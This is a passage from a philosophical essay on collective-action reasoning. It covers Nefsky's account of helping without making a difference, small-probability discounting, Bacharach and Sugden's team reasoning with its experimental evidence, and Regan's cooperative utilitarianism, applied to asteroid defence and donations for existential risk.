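Nefsky doesn't think expected value can solve the problem in general. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she instead argues against a common assumption behind the problem, that an act can help bring about an outcome only if it could make a difference to whether the outcome occurs. A voter may know that her ballot won't change the result, but she can still see herself as making some progress toward electing the better candidate.

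For Nefsky, a contribution must not only be among the causes of an outcome but also be of a kind that the outcome may still need. For example, people might use buckets to bail out a sinking ship that also has infallible pumps, which will start just before it is too late. If the people remove enough water in time, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but the bailing is superfluous because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway. Katz, who writes about complicity in consumption, is content to show that a purchase contributes causally to a harm, even when far more people buy the product than the harm requires.

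Asker describes an account on which an act of a certain kind could help bring about an outcome if two conditions hold at the time.

- The outcome may fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way.
- The outcome may occur, at least partly because enough people do.

Without the pumps, bailing meets both conditions, even if the people on board will probably remove several bucketfuls more or fewer than they need to. Whether any one bucketful helped depends on what happens afterwards, but the possibility of helping is already a reason to pick up a bucket. For climate change, the relevant outcome is a morally significant reduction in the harm, since some warming will happen whatever people do.

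The reason is flexible. Nefsky agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a particular Sunday drive needn't be wrong, but she thinks people ought to leave their cars at home often enough. Judging whether someone has done so requires looking at her choices over months or years.

Critics doubt that the possibility of helping gives people the reasons to act that Nefsky says it does. Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards, because it doesn't provide a reason that both outweighs minor inconvenience and is present in all the cases the account is meant to cover. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, claims that the account gives the wrong results in some cases and that, where people do have a reason to act, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, holds that a person is obligated to contribute only if she can raise the probability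 of the outcome "to an appropriate extent". Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, proposes a rival account on which an act can bring an outcome closer to happening without determining whether it happens, and a person has a reason to make good outcomes more secure in this way.

Kosonen applies Nefsky's conditions to Asteroid. Nobody knows whether the asteroid will hit or whether enough operators will launch, and whether enough of them launch may partly determine whether it hits. The operators therefore have a reason to launch even if they ignore their own chances of making the difference, and Kosonen thinks the same is true of Shivani. Collective Difference-Making leaves open whether it is enough that other people face the same choice, and Nefsky's conditions imply that it isn't. If an operator is certain that everyone else will stay at home, and she ignores the chance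 that her own system would be enough, she can't help prevent the impact.

Kosonen adds in a footnote that Nefsky might not accept this application. In her 2011 paper, Nefsky considered cases in which each person has a tiny chance of triggering a result whatever the others do, and she doubted that such cases count as collective harm cases.

### From chickens to extinction

For someone who maximizes expected value, Kagan's argument extends easily to existential risk. Shivani's 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe does depend on the assumption Budolfson disputes, that her gift has the average effect. If a research group hires someone only when it has raised a full salary, most gifts of $10,000 may change nothing and a few may change a great deal. But she can still treat the average as her expected effect unless she knows how close the group is to raising its next salary.

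A discounter can accept the argument about chickens, because a 1 in 25 chance is far above every proposed threshold, including Buffon's 1 in 10,000. The argument about Shivani fails for most discounters, because a 1 in 10 billion chance is below most thresholds, though not Monton's. Hedden's repair makes the discounter's problem worse, since it preserves the expected value by letting the chance be arbitrarily small. The philosopher Alastair Norcross supposes that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, which spares 250,000 birds a year. If it responded only to groups of 10 million, the expected effect of one person's decision would still be 25 birds a year, but someone who ignores chances below one in a million would no longer count that as a reason to give up chicken.

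People also buy chickens repeatedly. Someone who makes 25 purchases, each with an independent 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, has about a 64% chance of triggering at least one. After 100 purchases the chance is 98%, so she has almost certainly affected some chickens. By contrast, if Shivani gave $10,000 every year for fifty years, her total chance of preventing the catastrophe would be only 1 in 200 million.

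Climate change also differs from extinction in that its harm accumulates by degrees, while humanity either dies out or survives. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another blog reply, discusses Nefsky's distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a very small one. A driver may well make climate harm very slightly worse, and a policy of ignoring small probabilities doesn't justify ignoring a small but likely effect. A donor can't prevent a ten-billionth of an extinction, only reduce its probability by that much. The contrast is not perfect, because the climate may have abrupt thresholds and work against pandemics may also prevent smaller outbreaks. But the less a risk allows for partial success, the less an argument about emissions applies to it.

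Helping looks more promising for the discounter, because a person may be much more likely to help than to make the difference. Suppose the billion dollars pays for one large research programme, to which every gift contributes. If the programme prevents a catastrophe, Shivani has helped to prevent it, much as everyone who votes for the winner of an election helps to elect them. Her chance of helping is then the same as the group's chance of success, 1 in 100,000, which is above a threshold of one in a million. If the money instead pays for thousands of unrelated projects and only one turns out to matter, she has helped only if her gift went to that one, and her chance of helping may be no better than her chance of making the difference.

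Asteroid is a case of the second kind. A system that misses does nothing to stop the asteroid, however many others are firing. An operator therefore helps only if her own system hits, and a discounter already ignores the chance of that happening.

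## How team reasoning works

An operator in Asteroid who ignores tiny chances has no reason to launch if she considers only what her own launch would achieve. In the theory of team reasoning, she can instead ask what the operators should do as a group, and then do her part. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory separately to explain how people act in two simple games that standard game theory handles badly.

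### Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma

In Hi-Lo, two players who can't communicate each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise.

It seems obvious that both should choose Hi, but it is hard to explain why. In standard game theory, a player looks for the best reply to what she expects the other player to do. Here, that means choosing whichever option she expects him to choose. But he is reasoning in the same way, so his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that two perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational can't reason their way to Hi.

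A player with no idea what the other will do might give each choice a probability of one half, which makes Hi worth 1 to her and Lo ½. Hi is her best reply whenever she thinks he has more than a one-third chance of choosing it. But assuming that he is rational doesn't justify any particular probability. If she settles on one half, she is treating his choice as a coin toss, although she knows that he is thinking about the same problem. In practice, people have no trouble with the game. Gold's *Team Reasoning* cites an experiment in which 54 of 56 people chose Hi.

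In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, best-reply reasoning gives a definite answer, but many people reject it. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, illustrate the dilemma with two people who fish the same waters and can each take a moderate or a large catch. The payoffs below, from their 2007 paper, cover two seasons, with the first fisher's listed first.

| | Second takes a moderate catch | Second takes a large catch |
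|---|---|---|
| First takes a moderate catch | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| First takes a large catch | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

Each gets more from a large catch, whatever the other does. If both take a large catch, each gets 6 when they could have had 8. Yet when people play such games once, anonymously and for money, 40 to 50 per cent typically cooperate.

### From "we should" to "I should"

Gold and Sugden trace both puzzles to the question each player asks. "What should I do?" has no definite answer in Hi-Lo and a disappointing one in the fishing game, whereas "What should we do?" has an easy answer in both. They present team reasoning as an argument that a single member of a group can work through. In this argument, *S* is the group, *U* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the group's goal, and *A* is a profile, which is a list that assigns one action to every member.

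1. I belong to *S*.
2. It is common knowledge in *S* that all the members identify with *S*.
3. It is common knowledge in *S* that all the members want *U* to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in *S* that *A* produces a higher *U* than any other profile.
5. Therefore, I should do my part in *A*.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player identifies with a group if she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. In Hi-Lo, *U* can be the payoff that both players receive, so the best profile is for both to choose Hi. In the fishing game, if *U* is the average payoff, the best profile is for both to take a moderate catch. A player who accepts the premises doesn't first have to predict the other's choice, so she avoids the regress that best-reply reasoning leads to. If the group has only one member,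 the argument is ordinary reasoning about how to get what one wants.

The case for accepting the argument rests on its similarity to individual reasoning. Someone who can get the outcome she most wants by turning left should turn left. If that inference is valid for "I", Gold and Sugden see no reason for it to be invalid for "we". The two kinds of reasoning can lead to conflicting conclusions, as they do in the fishing game, but Gold and Sugden think their premises are inconsistent, because a person can't treat herself as a separate agent and as part of a larger one in the same piece of reasoning.

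The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks anyone who recommends cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma has analysed the wrong game. If the payoffs already include everything the players care about, a player who gets more from a large catch must want to take it. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants when she thinks of herself as acting alone, and that she may want something else as a member of a pair.

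One can also question the last step, from what we should do to what I should do. Bacharach considered it a matter of logic: if you and I should pass each other on the left, then I should pass you on the left. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, acknowledges that not everyone accepts this but argues that ordinary decision theory needs a similar step. A person carries out a plan through a series of choices at different times, and what suits her at one moment may not suit her over her life. Gold suggests elsewhere that people resist temptation by reasoning as a "team over time". This would explain why a driver who can't bind her future self should still fasten her seatbelt for every mile. It would also mean that the same reasoning applies to pooling one person's choices over time and pooling the choices of many people.

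### Why altruism isn't enough

Team reasoning differs from altruism, which makes no difference in Hi-Lo because the players' interests already coincide. If each player values the other's payoff as much as her own, the payoffs become 4 for both choosing Hi, 2 for both choosing Lo and 0 otherwise, and if each expects the other to choose Lo, both will still choose Lo. A dislike of inequality doesn't help either, because the players' payoffs are always equal. A wish to repay kindness also doesn't help, because two players who choose Lo are each being as kind as they can, given the other's choice.

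In the fishing game, altruism changes the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose both fishers want to maximize their average payoff, which is 8 if both take a moderate catch, 6 if both take a large one and 5 if they differ. The game is then a version of Hi-Lo, and each fisher should still take a large catch if he expects the other to.

Altruism solves some prisoner's dilemmas. If a fisher who took a moderate catch alone got 5 instead of 0, the two fishers' average payoff would be 7.5 when their choices differed, and an altruist would do better with a moderate catch whatever the other did. In general, when people share a team's goal but reason individually, the team's best plan is already an equilibrium, but like Malin and Jill at the pizza restaurant, they may end up in a worse one.

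### Bacharach and Sugden on what a team is for

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team aims for. Bacharach expected teams to prefer any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none, and to be fair in simple cases, but he treated both as hypotheses to test. In one illustration he used the average payoff as the team's goal. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If the first defects while the second cooperates, the first gets 5 and the second gets nothing. The average is then 2.5, higher than when both cooperate, so a team that maximizes it would have the second player get nothing. Bacharach did not object to such sacrifices in principle, and he thought group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements die for their cause.

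Sugden thinks of team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so he would reject that plan. Under his 2015 definition, a profile is mutually beneficial only if it gives each player more than she could guarantee herself alone (1 in this game) and everyone's participation is necessary to achieve it. This requirement protects individual members, but it doesn't pick out the best plan. In Hi-Lo, neither player can guarantee herself more than 0, so both choosing Lo also counts as mutually beneficial.

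Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about how people come to reason as a team. Bacharach thinks it happens through a psychological process outside a person's control. A person sees a problem as "ours" or "mine" much as she sees an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. She is more likely to see it as "ours" if she notices a common interest, and less likely if she notices that the other player could double-cross her. Sugden thinks a person chooses to endorse team reasoning, and acts on it only if she has assurance that the others will too. Both think a person can't choose between individual and team reasoning by asking which better achieves her goals, because any goal already belongs either to her or to the team.

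Sugden's definition fits Asteroid badly. No single operator has to take part for the group to have about a 95% chance of success, unless one counts the 5 in a billion that each launch adds, and a discounter ignores that. A discounter who wants to justify launching therefore needs something closer to Bacharach's view of what a team can aim at.

### Do people reason this way?

Both men meant team reasoning to describe how people actually think, but this is hard to test. People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may simply be altruistic, and almost everyone already chooses Hi in Hi-Lo. Experimenters have therefore made coordination harder and compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory. In that theory, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to a random choice, and others choose the best reply to those players.

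Karpus and Gold describe a 2010 experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which two players had to match on one of four options. Three options paid each player 10 and the fourth paid each player 9, and the players couldn't tell the three 10s apart. Under a rival theory to team reasoning, players who expect a random choice from their partner avoid the 9, because it is worth 2.25 on average and a 10 is worth 2.5. Team reasoners see that if both aim for a 10, they will match only a third of the time and get 3⅓ on average, so they choose the 9, which they can be sure of matching on. The results in Amsterdam favoured team reasoning, while those in Nottingham tended to favour the rival theory. Bardsley and colleagues speculated that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced people, since participants in Amsterdam also had to pick the odd one out from lists.

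Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden ran a similar experiment in 2013 with eleven games, in which two players tried to choose the same slice of a pie cut into three. One slice always stood out, and the experimenters assumed that team reasoners would choose it. It was the most common choice in seven games. The table shows four of the eleven.

| Payoffs for matching on each of the two similar slices | Payoffs for matching on the distinctive slice | Players who chose the distinctive slice |
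|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 or 10, 9 | 11, 11 | 99% |
| 9, 10 or 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 10, 10 or 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 9, 10 or 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |

The third row counts against the experimenters' version of team reasoning. Two players could have been sure of 9 each by both choosing the distinctive slice, but most players chose a slice worth 10, which gave them only an even chance of matching. Cognitive hierarchy theory can explain the results of the four games in which team reasoning failed and three of those in which it succeeded. Karpus and Gold point out that a different assumption, that the team seeks the greatest benefit its members all share, would fit ten of the eleven games. They applied this assumption after the results were in, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

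Other experiments used games whose only equilibrium is worse for both players than some other outcome. In one by Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), slightly more than half of the participants chose the team's best option in four games, and 86% did so in a fifth. Sugden replied that cognitive hierarchy theory would predict the same behaviour. In 2014, Colman and other colleagues tried twelve games that were more complicated, and the choices were too scattered to show which way of reasoning was most common. Karpus and Gold judged the evidence "at best, mixed", but Colman and Gold (2017) called team reasoning a "convincing solution" to coordination problems that orthodox game theory can't explain.

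Later work examines when people reason as a team. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) gave players an incentive to explain their thinking. Team reasoning was important when both players got the same payoffs, but when the payoffs differed, people often tried to outguess each other and failed to coordinate. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) found in two studies that coordination was related to how strongly players identified with their group.

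In the most recent experiment, reported in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) had people bargain without communicating by claiming discs, some near them and some farther away. Claiming every disc was the dominant choice, but only 35% to 63% of players did so, depending on the game. Most of the others claimed the share that Isoni and Sugden expected from team reasoners. So some people probably reason as a team in small, simple games with a clear common interest. This is weak evidence about what millions of strangers would do, and it doesn't show what they ought to do.

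### Thirty million team reasoners

To apply Gold and Sugden's argument to Asteroid, let the group be the 30 million operators and let *U* be the expected number of lives saved, minus the cost of the launches. The Earth has no chance of survival if nobody launches and about a 95% chance if everyone does. A team reasoner sees that the profile in which everyone launches is far better, and launches because that is her part in it.

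The fourth premise requires one profile to be better than all the others. Since the last launch saves only about 40 lives in expectation, having everyone launch is best only if the downsides of each launch are less bad than losing that many lives. If they were as bad as losing 300 lives, it would be best for about 10 million operators to launch. A vast number of profiles would then tie for best, each with a different set of 10 million operators launching, and Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do when profiles tie. The operators could each launch with a probability of about one third, but they would have to agree on that solution too.

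Team reasoners who ignore small chances also have to decide which chance to compare with their threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. If they compare everyone launching with everyone but one launching, the difference is only 5 in a billion, so they would excuse that operator to save the cost of her launch. They could excuse the next operator for the same reason, and so on until nobody was left. To avoid this, they have to compare each profile with the one in which nobody launches. Any profile with at least eleven launches then passes the threshold, and when they compare those profiles by their full expected value, the best is the one in which everyone launches.

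How much difference team reasoning makes depends on how an operator would have treated small chances if she had reasoned alone. The table assumes that the loss from a launch is less than 40 lives.

| Operator | What she does if she reasons alone | What changes if all reason as a team |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value | Launches, whatever the others do | Nothing |
| Ignores outcomes with a chance below one in a million | Launches if she expects at least ten others to | They choose everyone launching over nobody launching |
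| Ignores her own chance of making a difference if it is below one in a million | Never launches | She launches |

The operator in the middle row is playing a large version of Hi-Lo. Expected-value maximizers can face the same problem, but with existential risk the stakes often make the choice easy. Suppose two funders have $500 million each and an AI safety programme works only if both pay for it. On Kosonen's figures, funding it together would save about 120 million lives in expectation. If both bought bednets instead, they would save 250,000 lives, and if only one did, she would save 125,000. Each funder would save more lives in expectation by supporting the programme if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 900 chance that the other will.

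Team reasoning reverses the verdict for the operator in the last row. It also lets her answer the objection that none of her own options has a 95% chance of success. The group has an option with that chance, which is a profile, and she chooses her own action because it is part of that profile. She can still refuse Pascal's mugger, since a group that pays him has no better chance than one person does.

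This answer works only if the group is the right unit of choice. Someone who judges an action by her own chance of making a difference can agree that the conclusion follows from the premises but deny that she identifies with 30 million strangers, or that they all know she does. Bacharach and Sugden describe how people come to think as members of a group, but neither argues that a person who thinks only as an individual is making a mistake.

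## When a person may reason as a member of the group

An operator in Asteroid can reason as part of a team only if she identifies with the operators as a group and has some view about whether the others do too. Gold and Sugden assume in their argument that everyone identifies with the group and that everyone knows this. Real groups fall well short of that, and Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a member should do when some of the others may be reasoning as individuals.

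### Bacharach's allowance for people who don't join in

Bacharach doesn't treat identifying with the group as a choice, so in his theory of circumspect team reasoning each member has a probability, ω, of seeing the problem as "ours" and reasoning as part of the team. Members who reason this way pick the plan that is best for the group on average, allowing for the chance that others won't carry out their parts.

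Gold works this out for the prisoner's dilemma, and her formula also fits the fishing game. Suppose the pair's goal is the average payoff, which is 8 if both fishers take a moderate catch, 6 if both take a large one and 5 if they differ. The plan is for each to take a moderate catch if he identifies with the pair. Both identify with probability ω², only one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The plan's expected payoff is therefore

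8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

If both take a large catch, the average is 6 for certain. The plan beats this only if ω exceeds one half. At ω = 0.75 it is worth 6.75, and at ω = 0.25 it is worth 5.75.

In other games a team reasoner should cooperate however unlikely the other player is to do the same. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, give an example in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The total is therefore 6 with two cooperators, 5 with one and 2 with none. A player who wants to maximize the total will cooperate even if she is certain that the other player will defect.

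Bacharach assumes that people who see a problem as "ours" also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This is plausible for two people facing the same small problem, but less so for 30 million strangers. He also notes that someone might identify with a group without reasoning as a team, in which case ω is the probability that a person identifies with the group multiplied by the probability that someone who identifies with it reasons as a team. If 80% of the operators identify with the group and half of those reason as a team, ω is 0.4.

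### Sugden's demand for assurance

Sugden objects to a theory that lets a person cooperate at her own expense while the other player takes advantage of her. He compares endorsing team reasoning to making a conditional commitment. She may act on it only if she has reason to believe that every other member identifies with the group, accepts its goal, and will act on the same commitment. She has reason to believe this, in Sugden's sense, if she can infer it from things she already accepts.

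Assurance that others will cooperate might come from public commitments, long experience of how people behave, or even an announcement over a loudspeaker. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden argues that people can have this assurance even if nobody is obliged to reason as a team. But a person who is sure that everyone else will cooperate still has to decide whether she endorses team reasoning.

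Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's players will reason as a team only if ω is 1. No group of millions could meet that standard. If each operator were 99.9999% likely to take part, the chance that all 30 million would do so is about 1 in 10 trillion. For a large group, the condition must instead be assurance that enough others will take part, and how many are enough depends on how their contributions combine.

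### Two versions of Asteroid

In the original version, each system has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of stopping the asteroid. If each operator launches with probability ω, her chance of launching and succeeding is ω × 10⁻⁷, so the group's chance of success is 1 − (1 − ω × 10⁻⁷)³⁰ ᵐⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−3ω).

Suppose instead that the systems work only in combination. They are certain to stop the asteroid if at least 20 million operators launch, and certain to fail otherwise.

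| Probability that each operator takes part (ω) | Chance of success with independent systems | Chance of success if 20 million must launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 26% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 78% | almost none |
| 0.7 | 88% | almost certain |
| 1 | 95% | certain |

With independent systems, an operator needs almost no assurance that the others will launch. Eleven launches are enough to raise the group's chance above one in a million, and even if ω were only one in a million, she could expect 30. Her own launch is more valuable if she doubts the others. It saves about 590 lives in expectation if only a tenth of them launch, compared with about 40 if they all do.

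When 20 million must launch, the same doubts can make launching pointless. At ω = 0.5, about 15 million operators take part, give or take a few thousand, so the group has no realistic chance of reaching 20 million. A circumspect team reasoner would stay at home to avoid a useless sacrifice. At ω = 0.7, about 21 million take part and success is almost certain. Nearly all of the increase in the probability of success happens as ω rises from 0.6664 to 0.6669.

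The jump is this sudden only because the calculation treats ω as known and the operators' decisions as independent. A real operator would be unsure about ω. If she thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, she would give the group a one in three chance of success, which is the chance that ω is above two thirds. If she then learned that ω was between 0.6 and 0.8, and thought every value in that range equally likely, the group's chance would rise to two in three. Better information about the others can therefore greatly affect whether she should launch.

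It can also show that the group doesn't need her. If she knows that ω is 0.7, she can expect about a million more launches than necessary. The best plan for the team would excuse most of those extra operators, but she can't tell whether she is one of them.

Shivani's gift to AI safety is closer to the first version, because Kosonen's figures assume that every dollar reduces the risk by the same amount. But her group has much less room for people to drop out. If only a tenth of the 100,000 donors give, the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, which is the threshold in the worked examples. The 30 million operators, by contrast, start with a chance almost a million times the threshold. If the research also needed a minimum budget to achieve anything, Shivani's gift would fit the second version, and she would need to know a good deal about what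 other donors were planning.

### Do people who work on existential risk form a team?

The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote Sugden's view that a team exists to the extent that its members think of themselves as belonging to it. By that standard, the people who work on existential risk are at best partly a team. Colleagues at one research institute may well think of their work as a joint effort, but an astronomer who looks for asteroids, a vaccine researcher and a donor to AI safety may never have heard of one another and may not think of themselves as working on the same problem.

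Everyone has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, so if Bacharach is right that noticing a common interest encourages identification, more people may identify with the group than this suggests. But some people who feel part of a shared effort still choose where to give by asking what their own gift will add. They identify with the group without reasoning as a team. Bacharach noted this difference when he split ω into two probabilities.

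Disagreement about priorities causes a separate problem. A donor who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger may regard asteroid detection as a waste of money, while an astronomer may think the AI risk is speculative. They can share a goal and even think of themselves as one group, but they won't agree on which plan is best. A team reasoner does her part in the best plan for the group, so the two have no common answer until they settle that disagreement or divide into smaller teams.

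Pledges may not provide enough assurance. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point with a version of the Stag Hunt, which Gold and Colman describe. Two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together. If one hunts a stag alone, he gets nothing and the other gets 8 for hunting a hare. If both hunt hares, they get 7 each. Each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever he plans to do, so the other can't infer his plans from his promise to hunt it. Similarly, someone who wants an AI safety programme to succeed would like others to fund it whether or not she funds it herself.

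A pledge is better evidence if the person would lose something by breaking it or has kept earlier ones. Money already spent is better still, and if an institution has published its grants for ten years, a newcomer has some basis for predicting the next year's. None of this shows that the other contributors reason as a team, which is what Sugden requires. But the group's chance of success doesn't depend on how they reason. A large funder who gives purely to maximize expected value adds as much to it as a team reasoner who gives the same amount.

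When a project needs a minimum amount of money, people can make their pledges conditional, so that nobody pays unless the total reaches the target. This protects donors from wasting money on a project that never starts. But a discounter who counts only her own chance of making the difference still has no reason to sign. She would expect her signature to change nothing if the total fell short, and to divert her money from bednets if the total reached the target. Such an agreement can provide assurance, but she will sign only if she also identifies with the group.

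### Trust without evidence

In *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, Roth (2014) argues that assurance raises a problem for team reasoning. If a player in Hi-Lo has good evidence that the other will choose Hi, Hi is her best reply, and she doesn't need team reasoning to choose it. Evidence that the other player is a team reasoner has the same effect, because it implies that he will choose Hi. But without such evidence, it isn't clear what entitles her to rely on him.

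Roth argues that even if human psychology leads people to expect others to think as a team, this wouldn't show that the expectation is rational. If it were rational because it was usually correct, an individual reasoner could rely on it too. He concludes that if team reasoning is both rational and distinct from individual reasoning, a team reasoner must have a right to presume that others reason as she does, even without evidence. Evidence that they won't cooperate can still defeat the presumption.

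This conclusion is awkward for anyone who thinks a person should trust others only on the basis of evidence. But Roth's argument depends on the fact that in Hi-Lo, a player who has evidence that the other will choose Hi can reach the same choice by individual reasoning. Many cases lack this feature. If one fisher learns that the other will take a moderate catch, individual reasoning leads him to take a large one. If an operator who ignores her own tiny chance of making a difference learns that everyone else will launch, individual reasoning still favours staying at home. Both can have ordinary evidence about the others and still need team reasoning to reach the cooperative choice. Roth's problem remains for an operator whose individual reasoning would lead her to launch if she expected at least ten others to, since evidence about them is all she needs.

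The presumption wouldn't help much with existential risk in any case. Most people plainly aren't working to prevent catastrophes, which defeats any presumption that humanity as a whole will do its part. A contributor would do better to use what Bacharach called restricted team reasoning, in which members know that some people won't take part and choose the best plan for those who will.

### Is it a mistake not to identify?

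An operator may have all the assurance she could want and still ask only "What should I do?" There remains the problem of showing that she should ask "What should we do?" Schinner (2024), in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning*, calls this the justification problem. Neither Bacharach nor Sugden solves it.

The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to determine which unit of agency a person should adopt. She pointed out that an individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about an outcome she prefers to anything she could achieve alone. Katharine Browne challenges this argument in *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018). She thinks team reasoning leaves a gap between the reasons a person has as an individual and those she has as a member of a team, and that Hurley doesn't show why it is rational for an individual to become a member.

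Gold and Colman doubt that any argument of this kind can work, because whoever makes it has to assess the choice by somebody's goals. Using the individual's goals already favours the individual over the group. A person makes each choice at a particular moment, yet most people don't conclude that what she wants at that moment should take priority over her interests across her whole life. Similarly, the fact that only individuals make choices need not give their goals priority over the group's. Using a standard that favours neither the individual nor the group seems to make the argument a moral one, and whoever makes it still has to explain why a rational person must accept that standard.

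Asteroid avoids some of this difficulty, because the operators already share an impartial goal. Hurley's argument still doesn't persuade a discounter who considers only her own chance of making a difference. Unless her example brings in many others, identifying with the group adds at most one launch. She will ignore that launch's tiny chance of saving the Earth when deciding whether to identify, just as she did when deciding whether to launch. An expected-value maximizer would count that chance, but she would launch even without identifying with the group.

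Elizabeth Anderson argues, without relying on those benefits, that a person's reasons depend on who she takes herself to be. She draws on Christine Korsgaard's idea of practical identity. Someone who thinks of herself purely as an independent agent has no reason to vote in a large election if her vote won't change the result. But if she thinks of herself as one of a party's supporters, she has reason to do her part in getting its candidate elected. Similarly, an operator who thinks of herself as a member of humanity would have reason to do her part in saving it.

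Schinner raises two objections to Anderson's account. The first is that Anderson doesn't explain why a person should identify with humanity or why that identity should take priority over others. The second is that she doesn't adequately explain what the independent agent is or how it relates to a person's social identities. Schinner adds that Korsgaard's own theory can answer the first objection, but only by giving up team reasoning.

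The first objection is the more serious one for Shivani. She may also belong to a family, a profession and a circle of people who fund bednets, and each of those groups could ask her to do her part in a different plan. If nothing requires her to put humanity first, she makes no mistake by funding bednets with the people she already thinks of as "us".

David Gauthier long argued that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be rational. He later proposed that rational players must aim for outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, but he admitted that he had no argument for making this part of rationality. Gold and Colman are pessimistic about finding one, and think a requirement to identify with a group would have to come from morality. A utilitarian, for instance, could use her moral theory to decide which groups to act with, as in Donald Regan's theory.

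They acknowledge that this would turn team reasoning from a theory of rational choice into a theory of moral choice, which many of its supporters never intended. That matters less for Shivani, who already wants to do as much good as she can. But wanting to do good doesn't by itself commit her to acting as part of a group, so she would need a moral theory on which she should cooperate with others who are willing to do the same.

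## Cooperative utilitarianism and the duties of unstructured groups

Cooperative utilitarianism is the moral theory that each person should join with whoever else is willing and do her part in producing the best results they can achieve together. Regan developed it in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) to fix a fault in act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have had better consequences.

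### Whiff and Poof

Regan illustrates the fault with two people called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence what the other does. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Since Poof hasn't pushed, Whiff would have lowered the value from 6 to 0 by pushing, so he acted rightly in not pushing. Poof acted rightly for the same reason. Both have done what act utilitarianism requires, yet they end up with 6 when they could have had 10. They would also have satisfied the theory by both pushing, so satisfying it is consistent with the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

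The game is a version of Hi-Lo in which the payoffs measure moral value, and what the players should do seems just as obvious. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, discussing a similar case, argued that two people who know each other to be rational, well-meaning and well informed will reach the best outcome. Regan agrees that both should push, but he points out that Mackie never uses the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, that principle requires Whiff not to push either.

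One could instead require everyone to do her part in whatever pattern of behaviour would be best for all. If Whiff and Poof both followed this rule, they would get 10. But the rule would require Whiff to push even if he knew that Poof wouldn't, and they would then get nothing instead of 6.

Regan wants a theory that avoids both faults. He calls a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best results they can, given what everyone else does. He proves that a theory cannot be adaptable if it specifies only which act to perform, so his own also specifies how people should decide.

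### Regan's five steps

A person who follows cooperative utilitarianism goes through five steps.

1. She holds herself ready to do her part in a joint effort with anyone else who is willing.
2. She works out which other people are willing and understand the situation well enough to cooperate.
3. She predicts how everyone else will behave, allowing for any influence the cooperators have on them.
4. She identifies the best plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour.
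5. She does her part in the plan.

If Whiff and Poof both satisfy the theory, they recognize each other as cooperators and push. If Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff is the only cooperator, and the best he can do is not push either. Someone with nobody to cooperate with only has to satisfy act utilitarianism.

The second step is the hardest. Part of being a cooperator is correctly identifying the other cooperators, so the definition seems circular. Jonathan Harrison had made this objection to an earlier proposal by the economist Roy Harrod, and Regan spends two difficult chapters and an appendix answering it. He admits that his theory still has a defect but argues that no theory could do better.

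In Asteroid, an operator can't check the intentions of 29,999,999 other people, so she can only estimate how many will cooperate. Regan accepts that a rough estimate is good enough in practice. She must also separate the cooperators from people who will launch for reasons of their own, because the theory treats those people as part of the circumstances. The table shows how much this matters.

| Cooperators | What the other operators do | Chance of success without the cooperators | Chance of success with them |
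|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Nobody launches | 0 | 63% |
| 10 million | All 20 million launch | 86% | 95% |
| 1 | All 29,999,999 launch | 95% | 95%, higher by 5 in a billion |

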